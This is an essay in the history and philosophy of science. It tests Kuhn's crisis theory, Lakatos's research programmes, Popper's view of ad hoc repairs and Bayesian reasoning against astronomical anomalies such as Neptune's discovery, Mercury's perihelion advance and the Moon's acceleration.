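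Some fields have no paradigm yet. Kuhn's example is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when several theories competed and none explained all the known effects. People who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. They held a glass vial of water in one hand, connected the water to a generator, and got a severe shock when they touched the water with the other hand. This led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, although it took further work to learn why holding the vial mattered. Benjamin Franklin's experiments with the jar helped produce a revised fluid theory, which became the field's first paradigm.

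In a field without a paradigm, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each school starts from its own foundations, all facts seem about equally relevant, and people collect them more or less at random. They may often be surprised, but they share no expectation that a result could violate, so by Kuhn's definition their surprises aren't anomalies. Kuhn doesn't apply this definition strictly, and also writes of "anomalies" in early research on electricity.

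### When a puzzle becomes evidence against the theory

No paradigm fits all the observations. In the chapter *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn concludes that any puzzle in normal science can also be seen as a "counterinstance", meaning evidence against the theory. Whether it looks like a puzzle or a counterinstance depends on who is looking and on what else the field believes at the time.

The ether shows how this can change. From about 1815 physicists came to accept that light was a wave in the ether. The Earth should therefore drift through the ether as it orbits the Sun, but no instrument detected any drift. For decades this caused little trouble, because Augustin Fresnel, George Stokes and others suggested that moving bodies drag some of the ether along with them, and each version of this idea explained the results well enough. Then, in the 1880s and 1890s, physicists accepted James Clerk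 Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, and found ether drag very hard to fit into it. The old experiments now counted as anomalies, although nobody had found any fault in them.

Kuhn doubts that there is a general rule for which anomalies become urgent, but he gives several reasons from history why some did. An anomaly may challenge a basic principle, as the missing ether drift did for those who accepted Maxwell's theory. It may get in the way of something practical, as errors in Earth-centered astronomy did when people needed a better calendar. Progress elsewhere in the field may make it harder to ignore. Chemists had long known that some metals gain weight when roasted, although roasting was supposed to release a substance called phlogiston. The weight gain looked much more serious once they had learned to weigh the gases involved. An anomaly may also become urgent because it has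 lasted too long.

When enough of these reasons combine, the field enters a crisis. More of its leading people work on the problem, and they propose partial solutions that conflict with each other. They stop agreeing on exactly what the paradigm is, and may doubt solutions everyone had considered settled. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists studying gases. In the months before the new quantum theory of 1925, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli told a friend that physics was too difficult for him and that he wished he "had been a movie comedian".

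Kuhn says that a crisis can end in three ways:

- Normal science solves the problem after all, although people had despaired of it.
- The problem resists even radical new approaches, and scientists set it aside for a later generation with better tools.
- Someone proposes a new paradigm, and a struggle over whether to accept it follows.

If the new paradigm replaces the old one, Kuhn calls the change a scientific revolution. He insists that scientists never give up a paradigm without accepting another. They compare both paradigms with nature and with each other, and don't reject one just because a prediction failed.

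### Mercury without a crisis

Kuhn mentions Mercury's orbit only briefly, alongside the Moon's orbit and the speed of sound, which had also failed to match Newtonian predictions. He writes that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of Mercury, and that the discrepancy vanished with general relativity "after a crisis that it had had no role in creating". Scientists could recognize the discrepancy as a counterinstance and still leave it for later.

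This is slightly too strong, since Asaph Hall did propose changing the law in 1894. But he changed only one number in it, and nothing like a crisis followed. The crisis Kuhn has in mind was over the ether, and it led to Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Special relativity rules out any influence that travels faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. Einstein would therefore have needed a new theory of gravity even if Mercury's orbit had matched Newton's predictions.

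Mercury is an awkward case for Kuhn's theory that anomalies lead to crises and crises to revolutions. Kuhn writes of the anomalies that stubbornly resist a paradigm that "this type alone gives rise to new theories". Mercury's anomaly resisted Newton's theory, and the theory that explained it replaced Newton's. Yet by Kuhn's own account, the anomaly did nothing to start that revolution. The signs of a crisis were in the physics of light, so an astronomer looking for them in the Mercury problem would have missed the revolution.

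Kuhn has a good defence. He claims that a crisis comes before a new theory, but not that every anomaly leads to a crisis. He says that an anomaly usually has to be "more than just an anomaly" to do that. Mercury's anomaly was old, but little else about it was likely to cause a crisis. It blocked no practical work, it concerned less than a tenth of the planet's perihelion advance, and unseen matter seemed an ordinary explanation. The failure to detect the ether was much more threatening. Once that crisis had produced a new way of thinking about space and time, Einstein could apply it to the old problem of Mercury's orbit. So Kuhn's sequence holds if the anomaly that starts a revolution can be different from the one the new theory becomes famous for explaining.

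But this makes the sequence much less useful for judging an unexplained anomaly. There was no obvious crisis in the theory of gravity itself between 1907 and 1915. Kuhn accepts that new theories sometimes appear when the trouble is barely visible, and cites Thomas Young's early papers on the wave theory of light. If a crisis can be that small, or can happen in a neighboring field, we can infer very little about whether an anomaly will need a new theory from the lack of a crisis around it.

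### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos was a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. He thought Kuhn had made the change from one theory to another a matter of psychology, a kind of mystical conversion, and he wanted a standard for judging whether the change was reasonable. He proposed one in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968).

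Lakatos judges a research programme rather than a single theory at a single moment. A research programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of laws. In the Newtonian programme, the hard core is the laws of motion and the law of gravity. The programme also has a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets and the reliability of the telescope. When a prediction fails, scientists in the programme keep the hard core and change something in the belt.

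A heuristic is a guide for doing research. Lakatos's negative heuristic is the rule against changing the hard core, and his positive heuristic is a plan for improving the belt. Newton's work illustrates the positive heuristic. Newton began with one planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed Sun. This contradicted his third law, under which the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both move around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, let the balls spin and wobble, and allowed the planets to pull on each other.

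Most of these steps had nothing to do with anomalies. Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would improve them. A scientist with such a plan can ignore many failed predictions, because a later version of the model may correct them. Le Verrier was still following Newton's plan when he recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn and then added a planet.

The danger is that scientists can protect the hard core forever. Lakatos illustrates this with an invented story, which he tells most fully in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. A planet strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian physicist proposes an unseen planet, and astronomers spend three years building a telescope large enough to see it. They find nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic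 field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Another satellite finds no field. He then proposes another explanation, or everyone forgets the matter.

The physicist never has to admit that Newton was wrong. Lakatos concludes that the theory rules out a particular observation only when combined with the claim that no other cause is at work anywhere in the universe, which nobody can check.

Yet when Lakatos told a similar story in 1968, he used it as an example of outstanding science. In that version each new proposal said something definite that people could go and test, and he supposed that some of the tests would succeed. His standard for judging a series of changes has two parts:

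> theoretical progress: each new version predicts facts that the version before it did not
>
> empirical progress: observers confirm some of these new predictions, at least now and then

A programme that meets both conditions is progressive, and one that doesn't is degenerating. Supporters of a degenerating programme may, for example, keep explaining failures after the event without ever predicting anything new that turns out to be true.

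This is also Lakatos's answer to the problem Duhem had left to "good sense". If a theory of gravity conflicts with the theory behind a telescope, logic can't show which is wrong. Lakatos advises trying to replace each one, then both, and keeping the combination that adds the most confirmed predictions.

### Scoring the repairs

We can judge the planetary cases by this standard, including Hall's exponent and general relativity, even though both changed the hard core.

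| Change | What it predicted beyond the anomaly | Did observers confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune, 1846 | A planet near 326°32′ | Yes, to within a degree |
| Vulcan or a ring of small bodies, 1859 | Dark spots crossing the Sun | No, only sightings that nobody could repeat |
| Hall's exponent, 1894 | Nearly 140 extra arcseconds per century for the Moon | No, the Moon's known motion ruled it out |
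| Seeliger's dust, 1906 | A large mass of dust near the Sun | No |
| General relativity, 1915 | Light bending by 1.7 arcseconds at the Sun | Yes, in 1919 |

Neptune passes Lakatos's test even though Le Verrier got its average distance and mass badly wrong, because the test requires only that some of the new predictions succeed. General relativity passes too. Vulcan counts as theoretical progress, since Le Verrier told astronomers what to look for, but not as empirical progress. For a short time in 1878, however, after the reports from Watson and Swift, a fair judge might have said that Vulcan had passed.

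It also matters whether we are judging the repairs for Mercury or the whole Newtonian programme. The repairs failed one after another, but they were a small part of the programme, which was doing well elsewhere. Because Lakatos asks for confirmed predictions only now and then, a programme can survive a long run of failures on one planet. Under his standard, astronomers would never have had to give up Newton's theory before 1915. Lakatos accepts this, writing that even if Mercury had refuted Newton's theory, only Einstein's theory made scientists reject it. In his view, an anomaly is often called "crucial" evidence decades after its discovery, when a rival programme has explained it and the old one has failed to catch up.

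### Can an old fact be new evidence?

At first, Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if nobody already knew the fact it predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that under this rule Mercury's advance could not count in favor of general relativity, because astronomers had known about it since 1859, although most physicists thought it was some of the best evidence for the theory.

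The philosopher Elie Zahar proposed an amendment, and Lakatos accepted it in a paper that they wrote together and that appeared in 1976, after Lakatos's death. Under the amendment, a fact counts as new evidence for a programme if:

> no rival programme predicts it, and
>
> either nobody knew it before, or people knew it but did not design the programme's hard core to explain it

Lakatos and Zahar argued that Mercury's advance met this condition, because Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems. They called the result an "unexpected present from Schwarzschild", believing that the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild had done the calculation. MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* points out that Einstein published the calculation himself, shortly before he had the final equations of the theory. The result was hardly unexpected either, since he had been hoping for it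 for years.

The amendment therefore works better if it depends on what Einstein used to build the theory than if it depends on what he had in mind. Mercury's advance then counts as evidence for general relativity but not for Hall's exponent, because Hall had fitted his formula to it and Einstein had not. But applying the amendment requires knowing how a theorist arrived at a theory, which the published theory may not show. Historians could check this in Einstein's case because his calculations with Besso survive.

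### Did anyone rescue Newton's law?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should say in advance what would make them give up a theory. He objected to ad hoc repairs, assumptions added only to save a theory from a failed prediction. The discovery of Neptune was a problem for him, because astronomers had kept the law of gravity when its predictions for Uranus failed, and this led to one of the great successes of science.

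*Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (Bamford, 1989) quotes Popper's longest published answer. Popper distinguished ad hoc hypotheses from auxiliary ones, which can be tested independently. He counted the Neptune hypothesis as auxiliary because astronomers could calculate where the planet should be and look for it. *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2018) quotes Colin Howson and Peter Urbach calling the new planet ad hoc but "vindicated". It complains that they misstate Popper's position, and the answer Bamford quotes supports that complaint.

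Bamford makes a more basic objection, arguing that Newton's law was never in trouble. Popper still treated Neptune as a way of avoiding a refutation, as though the law had been in danger until Galle found the planet. But the failed predictions would have counted heavily against the law only if astronomers had had good reason to think that no unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. They had no such reason, because they knew almost nothing about the space beyond Uranus. They had assumed that the list of planets was complete because this made the calculation easier, which did not require them to believe it. When the predictions failed, this was the obvious assumption to question. The discovery of Neptune then refuted it, although Popper preferred a milder word than "refuted" for auxiliary assumptions.

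Bamford thinks that Lakatos inherited the same mistake. If failed predictions constantly threaten even the best theories, scientists need to be stubborn to hold on to them, and Bamford calls this a "siege mentality". Lakatos's term "protective belt" does suggest a theory under attack. Smith describes a very different situation. As telescopes improved in the eighteenth century, astronomers increasingly studied how planets depart from the simple ellipses of Kepler's laws. Newton's theory didn't have to be defended against these departures. They became evidence for it, because the departures people derived from the theory agreed closely with the observations.

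I think Bamford is right about Uranus, but his argument gives a less comfortable answer for Mercury.

His test depends on how much people know about the place where the hidden cause is supposed to be. In 1859 astronomers had seen little of the sky close to the Sun, so unseen matter there was a sensible guess. By 1908, with the Lick photographs, they knew that region far better. Each search made it harder to blame an unknown body and strengthened the case against Newton's law, although Mercury's motion had stayed the same.

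### Verdicts in hindsight

Lakatos's standard depends on results, which take time to get. On 22 September 1846, the day before Galle looked, Le Verrier's proposed planet had produced a new prediction that nobody had confirmed. In September 1859, the same was true of the matter he proposed near the Sun. By Lakatos's standard, the two proposals were equal until observers had searched for both.

A theory with a poor record can also recover. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades purifying them, with mixed success, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. In the early twentieth century Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms can behave identically in chemical reactions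 and still have different weights. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two such kinds, with weights close to 35 and 37, and 35.5 is their average. Chemists had wrongly assumed that they could separate any two pure elements by chemical means. Lakatos tells this story and says that there was never any reason to abandon Prout's programme.

His own school produced a more embarrassing example. In 1974 Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that environmental explanations of differences in IQ scores between groups were a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, but that this one came very soon after Urbach's argument.

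Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and close friend of Lakatos, turned this weakness into a dilemma. If "degenerating" means that scientists should abandon a programme and funders should stop paying for it, the rule would end programmes like Prout's that might later recover. If it is only a description, and scientists may carry on as they like, the rule forbids nothing, and Feyerabend saw little difference between that and his own slogan, "anything goes". He dedicated his book *Against Method* to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist".

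Lakatos chose to let scientists stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. He said that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists. He had seen drafts of Feyerabend's argument for years before he died in 1974, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed reply in his surviving letters and regards the problem as still open.

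A partial answer to the objection is that a theory's past record can guide a choice without dictating it, as a bookmaker's odds do. An astronomer deciding in 1908 whether to spend ten years looking for Vulcan had good reason to care that half a century of searching had failed. But this answer works only if a good record makes future success more likely. Lakatos had criticized Popper for leaving out a principle of that kind, which would connect success in tests with truth, and the encyclopedia points out that Lakatos's own theory needs one just as much.

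### What to look for in a live anomaly

Faced with an unexplained anomaly, Kuhn would look mainly at the people in the field. He would ask whether its leading researchers were turning to the problem, whether they still agreed on what their theory was, whether they had begun to doubt previously settled results, and whether anyone had a serious alternative. Lakatos would look at the attempted repairs to the theory. He would ask what each repair predicted besides the anomaly, whether anyone had confirmed those predictions, and whether the repair followed from the programme's plan or someone had made it up to cover the failure.

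Kuhn and Lakatos would have judged Mercury's anomaly differently around 1900. Kuhn would have seen very little sign of trouble, because astronomers still agreed on Newton's theory and used it every day. Lakatos would have noticed that forty years of repairs had not produced one confirmed new prediction. That was the better warning, although it didn't show what was wrong with Newton's theory or what might replace it.

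They also disagree about what it means when a field has many competing theories. Kuhn sees either a crisis or a field that has not yet found its first paradigm, and in both cases he thinks something is missing. Lakatos thinks competition between programmes is the usual state of science. He would compare their records without waiting for the field to agree on one.

Kuhn and Lakatos disagree most deeply about what should settle a choice between theories. For Kuhn, there is no higher standard than the agreement of the scientists concerned, and Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, notes that he frankly admits some of them may never be persuaded. Lakatos thought that a programme's record was good or bad regardless of how many people it had convinced. If a whole field left a theory that was still producing confirmed predictions for a new one that had predicted nothing,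 Lakatos would think the field had made a mistake, even though Kuhn would call the change a revolution.

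## Whether the kind of anomaly can be known before the answer

### How long the answer took

Lakatos's test works only after people have looked, so an astronomer in 1860 would have wanted an earlier sign. The obvious candidate is how long the anomaly lasts. Astronomers found Neptune quickly, while Mercury's anomaly lasted for two generations. But the existing theory may still be able to explain an anomaly that outlives its discoverer.

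The difference between how long Uranus and Mercury took to explain shrinks a good deal if we start both counts from the same kind of event. Uranus took a little over a year if we count from the summer of 1845, when Le Verrier, who solved the problem, began work on it, to September 1846. The figure of 56 years for Mercury, from 1859 to 1915, starts instead from when the problem was announced.

| Counting from | Uranus | Mercury | Ratio |
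|---|---|---|---|
| The first clear sign of trouble | 25 years (Bouvard's tables, 1821) | 56 years (Le Verrier's report, 1859) | about 2 |
| The start of the successful attempt | a little over 1 year (Le Verrier, 1845) | 8 years (Einstein's letter, 1907) | about 6 |
| A different event for each planet | a little over 1 year | 56 years | about 45 |

Two cases can't establish a pattern. Three other anomalies in Newtonian physics took longer to explain than Mercury's, and none of them required new laws.

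One was the motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to Earth. The perigee turns together with the apogee, so this is the same anomaly that made Clairaut doubt Newton's law for eighteen months, from 1747 to 1749. Kuhn, in *The Response to Crisis*, says the anomaly lasted sixty years because he counts from Newton's original computation. Smith notes that Clairaut also had another reason to suspect the law close to the Earth. Surveys in Lapland and near the equator had made the Earth look more flattened than the measured strength of gravity allowed, but the Lapland survey was inaccurate. Two independent discrepancies had seemed to point to the same flaw in Newton's law, which did not have that flaw.

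Another was the speed of sound. Sound is a squeeze that travels through the air, and Newton worked out that its speed depends on how strongly air resists squeezing and how dense it is. His answer was too low by a factor of about 1.18. He had assumed, in effect, that the air stays at the same temperature. Squeezing air heats it, however, and in a sound wave the heat has no time to escape, so the air pushes back about 1.4 times as hard. Laplace made this correction in the early nineteenth century. With modern figures for air at 15°C:

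> Newton: speed = √(pressure ÷ density) = 288 meters per second
>
> Laplace: speed = √(1.4 × pressure ÷ density) = 340 meters per second

The laws of motion did not change. The faulty assumption was about heat, and Kuhn remarks that the solution came unexpectedly from heat experiments done for a very different purpose.

The slowest of the three was the Moon's long-term acceleration. In the early 1690s Edmond Halley announced that ancient eclipse records implied the Moon was gradually speeding up. The effect is tiny, about 10 arcseconds in a century. Euler took it as evidence of a fluid filling space. In 1787 Laplace seemed to have explained all of it by showing that the other planets are slowly making the Earth's orbit rounder, which slightly changes the Sun's pull on the Moon. In the 1850s Adams carried the calculation further and found that the additional terms canceled about half of the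 effect Laplace had calculated, which reopened a problem astronomers had considered solved for more than sixty years.

The philosopher Immanuel Kant had published the missing part of the answer in 1754, but nobody had paid attention. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation. The Moon gains the angular momentum that the Earth loses, which changes the Moon's actual motion. Astronomers also used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so as it slowed, the Moon appeared to speed up. Confirmation that tidal friction is strong enough came only in 1920 and 1921.

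| Anomaly | Counted from | Explained | Years | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion of Uranus | 1821 | 1846 | 25 | An assumption (the list of planets) |
| Mercury's perihelion | 1859 | 1915 | 56 | The law of gravity |
| Moon's perigee | 1687 | 1749 | 62 | The calculation |
| Speed of sound | 1687 | Early 1800s | More than 110 | An assumption (constant temperature) |
| Moon's acceleration | Early 1690s | 1920–21 | About 230 | The calculation, then an assumption (a steadily turning Earth) |

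Mercury's anomaly, the only one here that needed a new theory, took the second-shortest time to explain. Anyone who had treated an anomaly's age as a sign of needing a new theory would have given up Newton's laws over the Moon or the speed of sound long before getting to Mercury.

### What two centuries of discrepancies tested

Smith's history of gravity research helps to explain why a long delay meant so little. Between Newton and Einstein there was only one short period when astronomers had no widely recognized discrepancy to worry about. It began when Laplace published his results on Jupiter, Saturn and the Moon in 1788, and ended about three decades later with the trouble over Uranus. For the rest of the time they used discrepancies to find forces and details that they had left out, and Smith describes this work as a loop:

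> calculate the motions from the law and every known cause
>
> → compare them with observation and look for a discrepancy with a clear pattern
>
> → find its physical source, and confirm the source by some other effect
>
> → add the source to the calculation and start again

Astronomers used the law to find the sources and then counted the sources as support for the law, which looks circular. Smith answers that the process could have failed at any stage, if a discrepancy had appeared whose source no one could confirm. The test also became harder at each stage, because every new source had to be compatible with all the earlier ones.

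His best example begins with the theory of the Moon that Ernest Brown published in 1919. It had more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity, but its predictions of the Moon's position were still off by up to 15 arcseconds, in an error that rose and fell over about 225 years. Brown added one more term, with no physical basis, to make the theory fit. Either an unknown force was acting on the Moon, or the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used as their clock, was uneven.

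In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones separated these possibilities by comparing the Moon with other bodies. If the Earth's rotation was an uneven clock, every body would appear ahead or behind on the same dates, by an amount that depended on how fast it moved, whereas a force on the Moon would not produce the same wave in Mercury's motion. Mercury covers about a third of the Moon's angle in a day, so its error should have been about 5 arcseconds. Spencer Jones found the same wave in the records of Mercury, Venus and the Sun, each in about the right proportion. This showed that the Earth's rotation was uneven, and in 1950 astronomers stopped using it as their standard clock.

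An error in any of a large fraction of Brown's terms could have hidden the wave or spoiled the match. The match was therefore evidence for the law and for hundreds of details that astronomers had already built into the calculation. Smith argues that this was stronger evidence than if Brown's theory had fitted the Moon from the start, because a good fit can come from adjusting constants.

The sources found in this way also remained valid under Einstein's theory, which he had required to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and steady. The 43 arcseconds are what remains after subtracting the Newtonian pull of the other planets, so when Einstein's formula matched them, it also confirmed the subtraction. Smith concludes that Mercury's anomaly was evidence that Newton's law is a very good approximation but not exact.

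This record of success gave astronomers good reason to think that Newton's law was very nearly right in the solar system, but it couldn't show that the law was right elsewhere. Gravity in the solar system is weak and almost unchanging, and before general relativity nobody could know that this made it a special case.

The anomaly that mattered also looked no different from the others. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that no single disagreement between theory and experiment "stands up and waves a flag". In 1895 Newcomb listed four discrepancies in the motions of the inner planets and compared each with its probable error, the margin that the true error has an even chance of exceeding.

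| Newcomb's discrepancy | Size compared with the probable error | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's perihelion | 29 times | General relativity explained it |
| The points where Venus's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's | 3 times | It vanished in a recalculation in the 1950s |
| Mars's perihelion | 3 times | Later figures were much smaller and agreed with general relativity |
| The shape of Mercury's orbit | 2 times | Smith does not follow it further |

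At least one well-known physicist doubted general relativity in the late 1910s because it didn't explain a discrepancy in the motion of Venus. The astronomer who redid the calculation decades later found that the discrepancy had disappeared but couldn't find out why. Newcomb's ratios give some evidence of whether an anomaly is real, since an effect 29 times the probable error almost certainly is. But the wave in the Moon's motion was also real, and it wasn't caused by a fault in Newton's law.

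In the twentieth century the motion of Uranus again showed small unexplained errors, and astronomers again followed Le Verrier's reasoning and looked for an unseen planet, but this time there wasn't one. In 1993 Myles Standish of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California found that the errors disappeared once he used a better mass for Neptune, which a spacecraft had measured as it flew past, and refitted the orbit of Uranus.

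### Anomalies that nobody had noticed

A list like Newcomb's includes only facts that somebody already considers a problem. Lightman and Gingerich argue in *When Do Anomalies Begin?* that scientists recognize some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. Until then, scientists accept the facts as given or ignore them. Lightman and Gingerich call this late recognition "retrorecognition".

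One of their examples comes from ancient astronomy. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn normally drift eastward against the stars, but each one occasionally reverses for a while. Ptolemy, whose system put the Earth at the center, explained this by having each planet travel around a small circle whose own center travels around the Earth. The planet appears to go backward when it is on the near side of the small circle. Astronomers had also long known that these planets go backward only when they are opposite the Sun. Ptolemy's geometry doesn't require this, so he had to give every planet exactly the right speed on its small circle to make it happen.

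For some 1,400 years, nobody seems to have found it odd that the outer planets appear to go backward when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. If the planets orbit the Sun, as Nicolaus Copernicus proposed in the sixteenth century, this has to happen. An outer planet appears to go backward when the faster Earth overtakes it, and at that moment the Earth is between the planet and the Sun. Even Copernicus didn't mention that Ptolemy had left the coincidence unexplained. Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the next generation, was the first to do so.

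Their other relevant example concerns Newton's theory itself. Inertial mass is how strongly a body resists changes in its motion, and gravitational mass is how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory gives no reason for the two to be equal, but they are, which is why a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Newton tested this with two identical wooden boxes hanging on eleven-foot threads. He filled one with wood, put an equal weight of gold in the other, and watched them swing together for a long time. He repeated the test with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. By the end of the nineteenth century, the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had shown that any difference between the two masses was at most a few parts in a billion.

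Physicists accepted this equality and canceled the two masses in their equations. Einstein built general relativity around it. In his theory, gravity is a curvature of spacetime that every body follows, so all bodies fall alike whatever they are made of. Newton's theory seemed to have lacked an explanation for the equality only after general relativity provided one.

Lightman and Gingerich use "anomaly" more broadly than this account does. Newton's theory allowed inertial and gravitational mass to be equal without explaining why, so their equality never conflicted with what the theory led people to expect. Their argument still matters for predicting which anomaly will need a new theory, because the most important fact may not be on the list of known discrepancies. An astronomer who studied Newcomb's four discrepancies in 1895 might have chosen Mercury's perihelion, but had no reason to add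 the fact that gold and wood fall at the same rate.

Not every unexplained coincidence hints at a new theory, though. Lightman and Gingerich chose coincidences that were eventually explained. The Titius–Bode rule for the planets' distances from the Sun was also a striking, unexplained regularity, but Neptune did not fit it. Lightman and Gingerich also say that scientists recognize some anomalies almost at once. When Ernest Rutherford found that some particles fired at atoms bounced backward, scientists soon saw that the accepted model of the atom had a serious problem.

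### A fixed prediction against an adjustable one

Mercury's orbit could at least have helped people choose between theories once they had more than one. Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of confidence, gives a rule for this:

> odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor
>
> Bayes factor = probability of the evidence under one theory ÷ its probability under the other

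Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, apply the rule to Mercury as someone might have done in the early 1920s. They compare general relativity with what they call a "fudged Newtonian" theory, which has one adjustable number that might be the mass of Vulcan, the amount of dust, the flattening of the Sun or the change in Hall's exponent. They take their observed value from Charles Lane Poor, a Columbia University astronomer who rejected relativity. He gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0.

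Einstein's theory predicts 42.9 and nothing else. If it is right, measurements should cluster around 42.9 with a spread of 2.0. The fudged theory is harder to handle because it could match almost any value. Jefferys and Berger assume that small departures from Newton are more believable than large ones, so they center its predictions on zero. They give them a spread of 50, because an effect much above 100 would have shown up in the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars. The numbers below are probability densities, which here means the probability per arcsecond close to the observed value:

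> Einstein: center 42.9, spread 2.0 → density at 41.6 = 0.16
>
> fudged Newton: center 0, spread √(50² + 2²) = 50.04 → density at 41.6 = 0.0056
>
> Bayes factor = 0.16 ÷ 0.0056 = 28.6

Poor's own figure therefore favors Einstein by nearly 29 to 1, even though the fudged theory can be adjusted to fit it exactly. The fudged theory could also have fitted 10 arcseconds, or a perihelion moving the wrong way, so its probability was spread thinly over all these possibilities. Einstein's theory put nearly all its probability on a narrow range that included the observed value.

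The spread of 50 is the weak point, since somebody had to choose it. Jefferys and Berger tried every other value and found that the factor never drops below 27.76. When they allowed not just a bell-shaped curve but any distribution that is symmetrical around zero and falls away on both sides, the factor was still at least 15.

A factor of 28.6 raises the probability of Einstein's theory to 97 percent for someone who started with equal confidence in both theories, but to only 22 percent for someone who had thought the Newtonian repair a hundred times more likely. The second person would have been reasonable to wait for the eclipse of 1919.

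Another difficulty is that Mercury's advance was already known, which is the problem Zahar's amendment was meant to fix for Lakatos. Philosophers call the Bayesian version the old-evidence problem. On the usual reading of Bayes' rule, a fact that is already certain can't raise anyone's confidence in anything. Howson rejects one well-known family of solutions and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution. Jefferys and Berger avoid the difficulty by working out what each theory would have predicted before anyone saw the data.

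The same reasoning supports keeping Newton's law for Uranus. If Le Verrier's calculation had been worthless, a planet somewhere along the zodiac would have had about a 1 in 180 chance of being within a degree of his predicted position. Galle found a planet there, and this favored keeping the law by a larger factor than Mercury's orbit favored Einstein's theory.

However, the calculation for Uranus needs Galle's observation and the one for Mercury needs general relativity, and people had neither when the anomalies were new. In 1900 an astronomer could have worked out the density for the fudged Newtonian theory but would have had nothing to compare it with.

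### How blame divides between law and assumption

Bayes's rule can also be applied to the problem Duhem left open, of whether to blame the law or an assumption when a prediction fails. The philosopher Jon Dorling tried this on the half of the Moon's acceleration that, as Adams had shown, Laplace's explanation did not cover. The candidates for blame were Newton's law and the assumption that influences such as tidal friction are too small to matter.

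Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, supposes that a typical astronomer was 90 percent sure of the law and 60 percent sure of the assumption. He also supposes that only about 2 percent of the astronomer's confidence in rival theories went to ones that would predict such an acceleration by themselves. After the failed prediction, confidence in the law falls from 90 to 89.7 percent, and confidence in the assumption falls from 60 to 0.3 percent.

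When Dorling swaps the starting figures for the theory and the assumption, nearly all the blame still falls on the assumption, so its being the less certain of the two doesn't explain the result. The blame depends instead on how well the rival theories predict what was observed. The last column of this table uses his formulas for the case where every rival predicts the observed result.

| Confidence beforehand | Afterwards, if 2 percent of rivals predict the result | Afterwards, if all rivals predict it |
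|---|---|---|
| Law 90%, assumption 60% | Law 89.7%, assumption 0.3% | Law 78%, assumption 13% |
| Law 60%, assumption 90% | Law 56%, assumption 7% | Law 13%, assumption 78% |

One objection is that nobody knows what probabilities a nineteenth-century astronomer would have given, so the answer may depend on numbers Dorling made up. He replies that the pattern holds over a wide range of starting values, and the table supports this. The 2 percent is harder to defend, because it has to cover theories nobody has thought of yet.

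For Mercury, this number matters most. In 1859 no rival to Newton's theory was known to give Mercury an extra 38 arcseconds, so by Dorling's reasoning astronomers were right to blame an assumption rather than Newton's law. In November 1915 there was a rival that gave 43. Mercury's orbit and the failed prediction had not changed, but much more of the blame now belonged to the law. On this account, you can't tell an anomaly's kind from the anomaly alone, because the division of blame depends partly on which rival theories people have invented.

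### What an astronomer could have used

The failed searches near the Sun did count against unseen matter before 1915, by an amount that depends on how good each search was:

> odds that the matter exists, after a failed search = odds before × chance that the search would have missed it

Suppose an astronomer in 1860 was 90 percent sure that a planet was disturbing Mercury. If a search with an 80 percent chance of finding the planet, if it existed, found nothing, the astronomer's confidence would fall to 64 percent. A second, independent search like it would lower that to 26 percent if it also failed. If each search had only a 10 percent chance of success, two failures would leave the astronomer 88 percent sure. The eclipse searches of the 1860s were closer to the 10 percent case, and the Lick photographs of 1908 were closer to the 80 percent case.

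The neutrino shows why failed searches should be weighed by how likely they were to succeed. Energy seemed to be missing in some radioactive decays, and Niels Bohr was prepared to consider that it was not conserved. Pauli proposed an unseen particle instead. Lahav and Massimi date the proposal to 1933 and the first experimental evidence to 1956, when physicists could use nuclear reactors as a source. The more than twenty years without a detection were very weak evidence against the particle, because until then nobody had an instrument likely to detect it.

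A repair that fits one body but fails on another is also informative. A heavier Venus and Hall's exponent both failed this way, and by 1903 Brown had reported that the Moon's motion ruled out the exponent. The real cause tends to fit several bodies, as when the Earth's uneven rotation appeared in the records of four. But a repair's failure on a second body counts only against that repair. Clairaut's extra term failed on Mercury, and the old law turned out to be fine. The case against a law becomes serious when repairs to the assumptions keep failing in this way and other people have checked the calculation, as Newcomb had for Mercury.

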